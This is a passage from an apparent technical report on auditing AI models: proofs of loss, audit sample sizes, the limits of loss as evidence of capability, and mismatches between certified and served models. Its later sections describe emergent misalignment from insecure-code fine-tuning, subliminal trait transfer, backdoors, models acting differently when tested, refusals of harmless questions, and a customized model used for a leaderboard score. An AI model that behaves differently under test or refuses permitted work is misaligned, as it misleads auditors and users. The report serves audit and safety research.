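Proving the training steps takes most of the computation in a zero-knowledge proof of training. zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, leaves out that part of the proof. The developer proves only that the finished model, with its committed weights, has a stated loss on text that an auditor picked.

This outcome certificate reverses the results for the one-weight models from the first section. The wrong-label run ends at w = −1 with a held-out loss of 2, so it would fail any sensible limit on the loss, although every training step was correct. A developer who typed in w = 1 without any training would pass. The "PoT" in the system's name, short for "proof of training", is therefore misleading, because a developer could get the same certificate for weights copied from a competitor.

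### Commit first, then choose the test

The protocol has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure of loss and a range of acceptable values. The developer turns the model's architecture and this measure into a fixed set of equations.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them, reports the loss *v* and proves that the committed weights give *v*.
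5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts the model if *v* is in the range.

If the developer saw the sequences before committing, it could train the model on them. Most existing schemes certify a model only on a fixed audit dataset. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) exploited this by engineering the training data. They could get a model certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit dataset when it scored under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

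Choosing the sequences late doesn't help if they come from a public test, because the developer may have trained on the whole test before committing. The auditor needs text that the developer could not have had, such as documents written after the commitment. The auditor can also use each set of sequences for only one round, because the developer sees them and can train its next model on them.

### From the claimed loss back to the weights

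The proof uses sumcheck, a method that lets an auditor check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose a table holds the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the developer claims they add up to 10. The formula T(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives all four entries when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, and it also has a value for every other choice of *x* and *y*.

The developer first adds up T(x, y) over the two values of *y* and sends the resulting formula, 3 + 4x. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10. The auditor then picks a random number, say x = 5, where the formula gives 23. Next, the developer sends T(5, y) = 11 + y, and the auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 12, add up to 23. The auditor picks y = 4, where this formula gives 15, and then only has to check a single value, T(5, 4) = 1 + 10 + 4 = 15.

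A developer who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula, such as 3 + 5x. At x = 5 this gives 28 instead of 23, so the developer has to defend another false claim in the next round. The developer escapes detection only if the auditor happens to pick a number where the true and false formulas agree, which here is x = 0. zkLLMPoT draws its random numbers from about 2²⁵⁵ possibilities.

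Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind. The proof starts from the claimed loss and works backwards through the model. At each layer, sumcheck turns a claim about the layer's output into one claim about its input and another about its weights. The auditor checks the claims about the input text directly, but the developer must open the commitment to prove the claims about the weights. Functions that aren't sums, such as exponentials, are handled with public lookup tables. The auditor recomputes these tables, because a developer who chose them could change the model's arithmetic.

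The soundness theorem bounds the chance that the auditor accepts a value other than the true loss of the committed weights on the chosen sequences. The bound is the sum of the chances of error in every sumcheck and table lookup (1,166 to 1,926 of them for the four main test models) and the chance of breaking the commitment. Liang and colleagues put the total at about 2⁻¹²⁷, less than one in 10³⁸. The theorem applies equally to good and bad models, which the auditor can tell apart only by using an acceptance range. Liang and colleagues say each new task needs its own calibration data to set that range.

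### How long a proof takes

Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for the largest model, which has 13 billion. Verification takes under half a second. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models and about half an hour for the largest.

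Liang and colleagues calculated these proving times by timing the main operations separately, on made-up data of the right dimensions, and adding up the results for one sequence of 512 tokens. For some of the other model sizes, including the largest, they estimated part of the time from measured curves. They do not report timing a complete proof of a real model's loss on real text, which could take longer. They also ran their tests on a GPU that nothing else was using, and found that sharing it could make the protocol up to 70 times slower.

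Still, the figures are promising. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that existing proofs of a model's output take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. Liang and colleagues' comparison with proofs of training is less useful, because Kaizen's 15 minutes per training step produces evidence of how the weights were produced, which zkLLMPoT doesn't provide.

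### One copy, one kind of text, one score

The certified loss is computed with a whole-number copy of the weights, while the developer would normally run the floating-point original. Liang and colleagues argue that the differences in loss that auditors care about are much larger than the precision of their whole numbers. But small rounding errors can build up over many layers, so someone would have to measure their effect on the loss. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) reports that always rounding down, instead of to the nearest number, reduced the accuracy of one small image classifier from 70.4% to 59.1%.

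A certificate also covers only the kind of text that the auditor tested. Liang and colleagues cite published experiments in which adapting models to specialist fields lowered their held-out loss in those fields. For biomedicine the loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99, and for computer science it fell from 1.63 to 1.34. But the same training raised the loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. On biomedical text, the model's uncertainty fell from that of an even choice among about 3.7 tokens to one among about 2.7. On the original text, it rose from about 3.3 tokens to 5.1. An auditor who tested only biomedical text would certify the improvement and miss the larger deterioration on the original text.

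The auditor can choose other scores, such as the difference in loss between two groups of people or the loss on a single document. A very low loss on a document suggests that the model was trained on it. For safety, Liang and colleagues suggest measuring the loss on examples of refusals. This measures the probability the model assigns to a refusal that somebody else wrote. It doesn't show what the model would write in reply to a dangerous request, and no loss figure shows what the model could do with better prompting. Liang and colleagues warn that a certificate "should not be read as a broader guarantee about a model's safety".

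### How many test items an auditor needs

A proof gives the exact loss on the chosen sequences. To draw a conclusion about other text of the same kind, the auditor has to choose the sequences at random and test enough of them. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent items needed to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.02 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689 / 0.0008, or 4,612 items. The table gives a rough illustration of the proving time on one GPU, assuming that each item needs a separate proof and that the total time grows in proportion to the number of items.

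| Largest error | Items needed | Time at 50 seconds each | Time at 131 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 10 hours | 27 hours |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 64 hours | 7 days |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 11 days | 28 days |

A developer with many GPUs could finish much sooner. Smaller models take far less computation to test. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) produced a proof about the fairness of a model made of 100 small decision trees, on 10,000 samples, in 42 seconds.

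The formula doesn't apply directly to a language model's loss, which rises without limit as the probability given to the correct token falls. At a probability of one in a million, the loss on that token is 13.8. The auditor could cap the loss at 10 per token, but this changes the measure, and because the range is wider, 100 times as many items are needed for the same error. Keeping the error below 0.02 would then take 461,110 sequences, or about 267 days at 50 seconds each. An error of 0.1, which is enough to detect the changes in the biomedical example, would take 18,445 sequences.

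Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound, so actual errors are usually smaller. In an audit of a film recommender, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used 600 samples to estimate an item's rank to within 5 percentage points, and the actual error was 1.1 points.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a way to avoid much of the work. The developer reports the result for every item. The auditor checks the average, then re-tests a few randomly chosen items. If *g* is the error the auditor wants to detect, the number of items still grows with 1/g², but the number of re-tests grows only with 1/g.

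An auditor could apply this to zkLLMPoT by asking for proofs of only some of the scores. To raise the average of 4,612 scores by 0.02, the developer would have to falsify at least 2% of them. With 150 random checks, the chance of finding a false one is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

At 50 seconds each, 150 proofs take about two hours instead of 64 hours. The guarantee is weaker, because a dishonest developer might shift the result by 0.02 without being caught, on top of the sampling error of 0.02. The developer must also commit to all the scores before learning which ones the auditor will check.

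The auditor still has to collect the 4,612 items, even with the developer's help. Couteau and colleagues prove that, unless the true score is close to 0 or 1, the number of fresh real-world samples needed grows with 1/g², however much the developer helps. With computer-generated test data the auditor needs only about 1/g samples, but people rarely care how a model does on synthetic data for its own sake.

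Disagreement about the scoring sets another limit. If the developer's and the auditor's graders disagree completely on 1% of answers and by up to 0.01 on the rest, their average disagreement can reach 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for this case works only if *g* is more than twice that, or about 0.04.

### Is the loss good for this kind of model?

Even an exact loss can be hard to judge. A model that is wrong 15% of the time may be excellent if the task is very noisy, or poor if another model of the same type would be wrong only 2% of the time. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, defined a guarantee that takes this into account. They call it PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of what algorithms can learn from random examples. The verifier should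 accept a model *h* only if

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

where L(h) is the model's loss on the whole data distribution, including examples nobody has seen, and L(H) is the lowest loss that any model in an agreed class *H* could reach. An honest developer should be able to convince the verifier with high probability. A dishonest one, even with unlimited computing power, should almost never get a worse model accepted.

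Goldwasser and colleagues also considered the gap between conformance and quality. They described a client who pays a company to train a model and then checks that the company ran the promised computation. This check wouldn't reveal skewed data, and a model "might have poor performance despite being trained as prescribed". Their verifier should reject a network that got stuck at a bad solution, even if every training step was correct.

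The verifier can estimate L(h) from random examples, so the hard part is L(H). For some classes, the developer can prove that no model does better. Suppose a medical test calls people ill if a blood value is above some cutoff, and the only question is where to put the cutoff. The developer reports two facts about the population:

- 15% of people have a value below 40 but are ill.
- 15% of people have a value above 60 but are healthy.

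Any cutoff of 40 or higher misses everyone in the ill group, and any cutoff below 40 wrongly flags everyone in the healthy group. So every cutoff is wrong for at least 15% of people, and a test that is wrong for 16% is within one percentage point of the best possible. The verifier only has to check the two percentages on a small random sample.

For models made of *d* such cutoffs side by side, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that verification takes roughly √d examples while learning takes about *d*. With 10,000 cutoffs, that means hundreds of examples instead of tens of thousands, depending on the constants. This guarantee is weaker because it allows up to twice the lowest possible loss, plus ε. They also found a class of models for which verification takes almost as many examples as learning.

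Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, later removed the factor of two for a broader class of cutoff models. They also proved that, for any class of models, the number of examples the verifier needs grows at least as fast as √d, where *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the class's complexity.

None of this gives an auditor a practical way to work out the lowest loss that a language model of a given size could reach. Mutreja and Shafer propose a more modest test, in which the verifier accepts a model if its loss is at most ε above the average loss of a particular training algorithm. This suits neural networks better, because their training algorithms are rarely proven optimal. But the test is only as demanding as the algorithm, so a bad model passes if the parties agree on an algorithm that usually produces bad ones.

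Users may also care about different data from the developer's, as when a hospital wants to know how a model does on its own patients. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) presents certificates that a developer publishes once and any user can check against their own data. The paper considers algorithms that learn from averages over the data, such as the average gradient at the current weights. The certificate lists the averages the developer got. If the user checks them and finds that they also hold for their own data, the result is valid for them too.

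The number of examples the user needs grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, while the number the developer needs grows with the square root. For 10,000 questions, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100. But the user has to repeat the algorithm's computation, and the certificate grows with the number of questions. If every entry of every gradient counted as a question, a certificate for a run like Open-1B's would have to contain about 130 trillion answers.

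*Refereed Learning* (2025) gives the verifier two competing developers instead of one. The verifier uses their conflicting claims to choose the better of two models, much as Verde's referee settles a dispute between two providers.

### Close to the best training loss

For some simple models, a developer can prove that the weights are nearly the best possible for the training data. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, presented such a proof in 2025. It works when the training loss is convex, meaning that it has no false bottoms where training could get stuck, and includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared size of the weights. In that case

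distance from the best weights ≤ size of the gradient / λ

A model with a single weight w might have training loss ½(w − 1)² and a penalty of ½w², so that λ is 1. The gradient is 2w − 1, which is zero at the best weight, 0.5. If training stopped at 0.6, the gradient there is 0.2, so by the formula the weight is at most 0.2 from the best one. The true distance is 0.1, which is within the bound. The developer only has to prove the gradient's value at the end of training, so the number of training steps doesn't affect how much computation the proof takes.

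Tan and colleagues wanted to stop a developer from trying many random seeds and keeping the model it likes best. A proof of training doesn't prevent this if the developer chooses the seed, because each run is correct. By choosing among 1,000 seeds, Tan and colleagues could push up to 13.4% of a model's confident predictions towards the opposite answer. A proof that the weights are close to the best ones gives the developer much less choice, because the best weights don't depend on the seed.

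A run that diverged would also fail the proof, since its gradient would be large, but the wrong-label run would pass. With the training label at −1 and the same penalty, the best weight is −0.5. The proof would show that a model with that weight is at zero distance from the optimum, although the model's loss on correct data is 1.125, compared with 0.5 for the untrained weight of 0.

Tan and colleagues tested their proof on logistic regression and support vector machines, both of which separate data with a weighted sum. They point out that some neural networks can be rewritten as convex problems. Ordinary language-model training is not convex, so a small gradient there could equally mean that training has got stuck.

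### Proving the training and the score together

A developer can also prove both the training and the loss of the same weights. ZKAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built, pairs a proof of training with later proofs that answer users' questions about the same data and weights. The developer takes the order of the training examples from a public source of random numbers. Each later proof hashes the weights again, so the developer can't switch to a different model after proving the training.

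If the user asks for the loss on fresh test data, the training proof establishes that the weights came from the declared training, and the loss proof establishes that they reach the stated loss. Both are necessary. For example, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained one classifier that identified skin diseases with 38.5% accuracy and another that identified flowers with 79.7% accuracy, and the training proof would be equally valid for either.

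| Audit with ZKAudit | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Whether a recommender ranks an item unfairly low, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Whether a flower classifier's training images resemble a copyright owner's | $108 |
| How recommendations would change after retraining with different inputs | $8,456 |

These prices are for small models. The largest had 3.5 million weights, and proving one step of its training on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against poisoned data. A test on fresh data might reveal poisoning that makes the model worse in general, but probably not a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase.

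For larger language models, an auditor could combine a less compute-intensive record of training with a proof like zkLLMPoT's. That proof could supply the verified scores that Liu and Sharma's leaderboard for Training Witnesses lacks. The training record would contain a hash of the floating-point weights, while zkLLMPoT commits to a whole-number copy of the weights. The developer would therefore also have to prove that the copy came from the hashed weights. Otherwise, the developer could train one model honestly and prove the score of another.

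Secure hardware could greatly reduce the computation such a combination needs. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or change, and sign a record of the program, its inputs and its result. A developer could run the auditor's test there on the floating-point weights and have the processor hash them in the same run. The auditor would need no mathematical proof, but would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key.

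## What held-out loss leaves open about capability and behaviour

Suppose a developer has proved that its model came from the declared training run and that the model's held-out loss is 2.25. An auditor then knows how the developer produced the weights and how well they predict one kind of text. Most people who rely on the certificate will instead want to know, for example, whether the model can write a working exploit or tends to give harmful advice. Held-out loss is useful but limited evidence about what a model can do, and much weaker evidence about how it behaves.

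### How scaling laws predict loss

Developers plan expensive training runs with scaling laws, which are formulas that they fit to small runs and then extend to large ones. A simple version is

L = E + A / C^α

where *L* is the held-out loss and *C* is the amount of computation. The developer estimates *E*, *A* and *α* from the small runs. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the run became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

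Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation reach losses of 4, 3 and 2.5, and *E* is 2. The part of the loss above *E* is then 2, 1 and 0.5, so each tenfold increase in computation halves it. For 1,000 units, the law predicts a loss of 2.25.

An auditor can use such a forecast to interpret a certified loss. If the large run ended at a loss of 3 instead of the forecast 2.25, it may still have followed its recipe exactly, but something in the recipe probably stopped working at the larger size. The comparison is fair only if the small runs used the same recipe and test text.

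### Evidence that loss predicts test scores

The broadest evidence comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which covers 31 public models. The study measured how well each model predicted recent text that it was unlikely to have seen in training, and compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks. The text was web pages for general knowledge, code for programming and research papers for mathematics.

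Huang and colleagues compared losses per character rather than per token, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits the 12-letter word "unbelievable" into three tokens, another splits it into two, and both need 12 bits to encode it. Their losses are 4 and 6 bits per token, although they predict the word equally well. Per character, both losses are 1 bit. An auditor who compares certified losses from two developers would also have to calculate them per character.

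In each subject, the correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that scores fell in a straight line as the loss rose. The models came from different organizations and varied in size, data and design, so this is strong evidence that loss and test scores are related. But the evidence covers only base models, which have had no training beyond pre-training, and losses on text that matches the subject of the tests.

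Developers can also predict scores without using the loss, if they keep the recipe fixed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights. On 12 benchmarks, accuracy *Q* roughly followed

−ln Q = A / C^α

For example, if accuracy is 61%, −ln Q is about 0.5. If *α* is 0.3, ten times as much computation halves this to 0.25, which corresponds to an accuracy of 78%. Formulas fitted to smaller runs predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of two percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

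Loss tracked accuracy closely in these experiments too. But predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss gave an average error of about 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 for predicting accuracy directly from computation, because errors in the two steps add up. The formulas also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on a collection of web pages, scores on code and mathematics fell to the level of guessing. A conformance certificate would help here, since the auditor could learn from the declared data that the model was trained on little code.

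*Predict before you train* (2026) similarly found that particle physics models with lower pre-training loss were better at filtering out background events after fine-tuning. The paper warns that this is not evidence that loss alone predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions.

### Where the prediction breaks down

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed data from an earlier study of 46 tasks. Scores improved linearly with a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as models grew, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or had no trend.

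The 39% figure understates how often loss is informative. A task on which performance jumps suddenly counts as a failure because nobody could have predicted the jump from the weaker models, even though models with a lower loss still do better on it. But a sudden jump is the worst case for an auditor who wants advance warning of a dangerous ability.

The relationship between loss and capability also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a passage-completion test, both groups scored similarly at the same loss when loss was measured on web text. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models scored much higher at the same loss. On a test of conversational question answering, changing the text reversed which collection seemed better. In a proof of loss like zkLLMPoT's, the auditor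 picks the text, and that choice could decide which of two developers' models looks more promising.

Loss on general text is an even poorer guide to the capability of models that have had further training in reasoning. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 such models by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text and compared this ranking with the models' results on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

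Patel and colleagues then gave each model solutions written by stronger models and recorded how it predicted every token, for example how often the actual token was among its five most likely guesses. A weighted combination of such statistics raised the agreement to 0.81, though setting the weights required real test scores from other tasks. An existing method that calculates a weighted loss on the same solutions reached only 0.33, so using the solutions as test text was not enough by itself.

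These results don't contradict the much stronger correlation found by Huang and colleagues, who tested base models on text from the same subjects as the benchmarks. Patel and colleagues used general web text to rank models that had been given several kinds of further training. Such training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting web pages. A certified loss on general text is therefore better evidence about a base model than about a model that has had further training.

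An average loss also hides differences between kinds of text. Suppose half of the held-out text is code and half is prose. A model with a loss of 2 on both has the same average as a model with a loss of 1 on code and 3 on prose, but the second model is probably better at programming. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes methods that assume the average is enough to predict every test score, and uses the losses on individual tokens instead.

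Difficult abilities are even harder to forecast, because small models usually score close to zero and leave no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives one example in which an ordinary forecast from the two smallest models in a family predicted nearly 100% on competition mathematics for a larger model that scored 12%.

They improved the forecasts by giving the models parts of correct solutions as hints. Even weak models solve some problems with enough help, so the researchers could measure how accuracy rose with both model size and the amount of help. They then calculated how accurate a larger model would be without help. This cut the error in the example from 88 percentage points to 3, and the median error across five model families from 21 points to 4.3.

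This method uses the models' answers instead of their loss. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked weak models of nearly equal ability by their loss on correct solutions. The ranking was partly right for competition mathematics and no better than chance for a set of expert-level questions.

Developers also learn to get more out of the same amount of pre-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the highest score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training computation. On four of six tests, estimates from older models still fitted newer ones, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising. An auditor who knows the exact amount of pre-training and the resulting loss therefore can't set an upper limit on what later versions of the model will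 be able to do.

### Ten runs of the same recipe

Two runs of the same recipe can also produce models that answer differently. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size used the same code, settings and text collection, and differed only in their random seeds.

Runs of the same size mostly had similar scores, but their individual answers differed much more. van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. On a test with four choices, where two runs would agree about 25% of the time by chance, this means that they chose the same answer on roughly

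25% + 0.5 × 75% = 62.5%

of the questions. All these runs could have had valid conformance certificates, and many could have had almost the same certified score. An auditor who had thoroughly tested one of them would still not know how another would answer a particular question. Larger models may agree more often, since the largest in this study was about a quarter of the size of Open-1B.

In two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss rose sharply during training and the final scores were unusually low. Replaying these runs would have revealed no fault, and the problem could not have been predicted from the recipe, because the other eight runs used it successfully. In this case, measuring the loss during the run would have helped.

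In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Forecasts based on a single run can also be misleading. In one set of forecasts by van Adrichem and colleagues, the average error was 3.3 percentage points when they trained most model sizes with several seeds, and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size.

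### A high score without consistent answers

A certified test score would be more direct evidence of capability than a certified loss, but scores often count only one attempt at each question, so they don't show how consistently a model answers. Suppose one model always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and fails the rest, while another has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Both score about 90%. With four attempts at each question, the first model gets all four right on 90% of the questions, and the second on about 66% (0.9⁴).

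*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of reliability. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question from every model and used them to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions in a group four times.

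| Model | One answer correct | Four answers to the same question correct | All 16 answers in a group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

If errors were independent, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's single-answer score would get all 16 answers right 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Averaged over all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

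Models could also succeed on one question and fail a close variant. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it failed. The other three questions had 11 failures in total.

Results also depend on how someone runs the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right 44.7% of the time at a high reasoning setting and 8.0% of the time with almost no reasoning. Changing this setting doesn't change the weights, so any certificate for the weights would be the same at both settings. Some failures also didn't reflect a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 4.4 points higher if it had not refused to answer some harmless questions.

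These figures exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the study did not measure how often one person would get 16 answers right. Still, a customer who plans to run a model thousands of times without checking its answers should ask for repeated tests on varied questions, even if the developer can prove a high score on one attempt.

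### Insecure code and harmful answers

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mention. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so it depended on the starting model as well as the data.

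Betley and colleagues also used two control datasets, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Neither had the same effect. If a provider had run all three jobs as declared, the certificates could not have distinguished them:

| Fine-tuning data | Replay of every step | Loss on held-out examples of the same kind | Harmful answers to general questions |
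|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Passes | Can be low | Yes |
| Secure code | Passes | Can be low | No |
| Insecure code presented as educational | Passes | Can be low | No |

For the insecure-code model, a low loss on the declared task would be a bad sign, because it would mean the model predicts flawed code well. The training steps would all be correct, as with the poisoned data that ReplayAudit's clients had committed to. An auditor would have to ask general questions to find the harmful answers. Asking the same questions before fine-tuning would show whether the behaviour was new.

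An auditor who scanned the data for security flaws would have expected the model to write insecure code, but would have had little reason to expect toxic answers about other subjects. The scan would also have flagged the educational examples, which did not cause the wider problem.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's safety alignment, the earlier training that makes it avoid harmful answers. If this is right, auditors should repeat general safety tests after fine-tuning, even when the new task seems unrelated to safety. The explanation also has to account for the control models, which did not develop the same behaviour despite their own narrow training.

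As with checks of training steps, a random sample of questions is much better at finding frequent problems than rare ones. With 300 questions, an auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of answers, but would probably miss one that affects 1 in 10,000.

### A preference passed on through numbers

A careful reader could have seen something wrong with the data in the insecure-code experiment, but in subliminal learning the data look harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues first produced the effect in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a student model on those sequences.

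The student sometimes acquired the preference for cats even though the sequences never mentioned them. When asked about its favourite animal, it might reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a much smaller open model. The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same base model.

A conformance certificate for the student would be valid, because the provider did train it on the declared numbers. A proof of loss would be no more help, because the declared task is to continue number sequences, and a lower loss on the teacher's sequences only means that the student predicts the teacher's output better. Asking both the original and the fine-tuned model about their favourite animals would reveal the change, but the auditor would have to think of that question.

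The instruction to the teacher would be the best clue, but an ordinary training trace doesn't include it, because the trace begins with the finished dataset. An auditor could ask the developer to record which model generated any synthetic data and what instructions it was given. The trace includes the student's starting weights, which would help the auditor check whether the student and teacher share a base model.

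The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, the fine-tuning method that ReplayAudit was built to check. If that is correct, an auditor could use the declared recipe to judge whether a student was at risk. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outside researchers can't easily test this explanation on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. A conformance certificate with a public recipe would settle whether the service used LoRA.

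### Using the training record to choose tests

Conformance certificates were not designed to detect these effects, but knowing the data and recipe can still help an auditor choose tests, as in Choi and colleagues' example of exploit texts. Betley and colleagues' experiment gives an auditor who finds flawed code in a fine-tuning dataset a good reason to test the model's answers on other subjects. If another model generated the data, the auditor can test the student for that model's known traits.

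The record can also help researchers establish what caused a problem. Comparing models fine-tuned on secure and insecure code is informative only if the models don't differ in any other way that matters. An outside researcher who receives such models from a provider would normally have to trust the provider's claim that they don't. With a complete training record, the researcher could check that claim, then repeat the training with several seeds to see whether the difference in behaviour persists.

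Many of these effects are easy to test for once someone has described them. An auditor could ask every fine-tuned model a standard set of general questions and compare its answers with those of the starting model. These questions will miss unusual traits that nobody has thought to test for. Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, so a harmful answer is stronger evidence of a problem than a harmless answer is of safety.

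## Whether the model served is the model certified

Most customers use a model through an API, which means a company runs the model on its own computers and returns the answers. Customers don't receive the weights, so they can't compare them with the certificate. The answers may come from other weights, or from the certified weights run in a way that changes the answers.

### What can change between the weights and the answer

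*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists models that a provider might serve under another model's name: a smaller model from the same family, an unrelated model, a version with further fine-tuning or a compressed copy. Compression stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so if those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.37 is rounded to 0.4. The compressed copy needs less memory and costs less to run, but its hash differs from the original's.

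A provider can serve different weights under the same model name. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would retire its V4 Pro model and answer requests for it with the smaller V4.1 Flash, according to The AI Downside's blog post *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). Although DeepSeek disclosed the change and charged Flash's lower price, a certificate for V4 Pro would no longer have applied to the answers.

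The same weights can also give different answers in different serving software. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models in six programs on the same type of chip, with the same precision and settings. One model with 7 billion weights scored between 61.9% and 78.5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, depending on the program. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points. Three of the other models had GSM8K scores that differed by less than half a point between programs, so the effect is hard to predict.

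Other companies also host Moonshot's open Kimi models. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between those companies' services and its own. Moonshot traced many of the complaints about low scores to wrong settings and published a set of tests for finding such faults. A full run of the tests takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs.

### Llama 4: a score from a customized version

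In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version" in its launch post, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted. LMArena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, as described in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

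heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that customized versions were not specifically against the rules and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta had not explained that the score didn't apply to the model people could download. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

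The votes were real, so the test result was valid for the version that earned it. Both versions could also have had valid conformance certificates, since the dispute wasn't about how Meta had trained them. But nothing linked the tested model to the released one. If LMArena had listed a hash of the weights beside each score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that the hashes didn't match. If Meta ran the tested version on its own computers, LMArena would also have needed evidence that the hash belonged to the model giving the answers.

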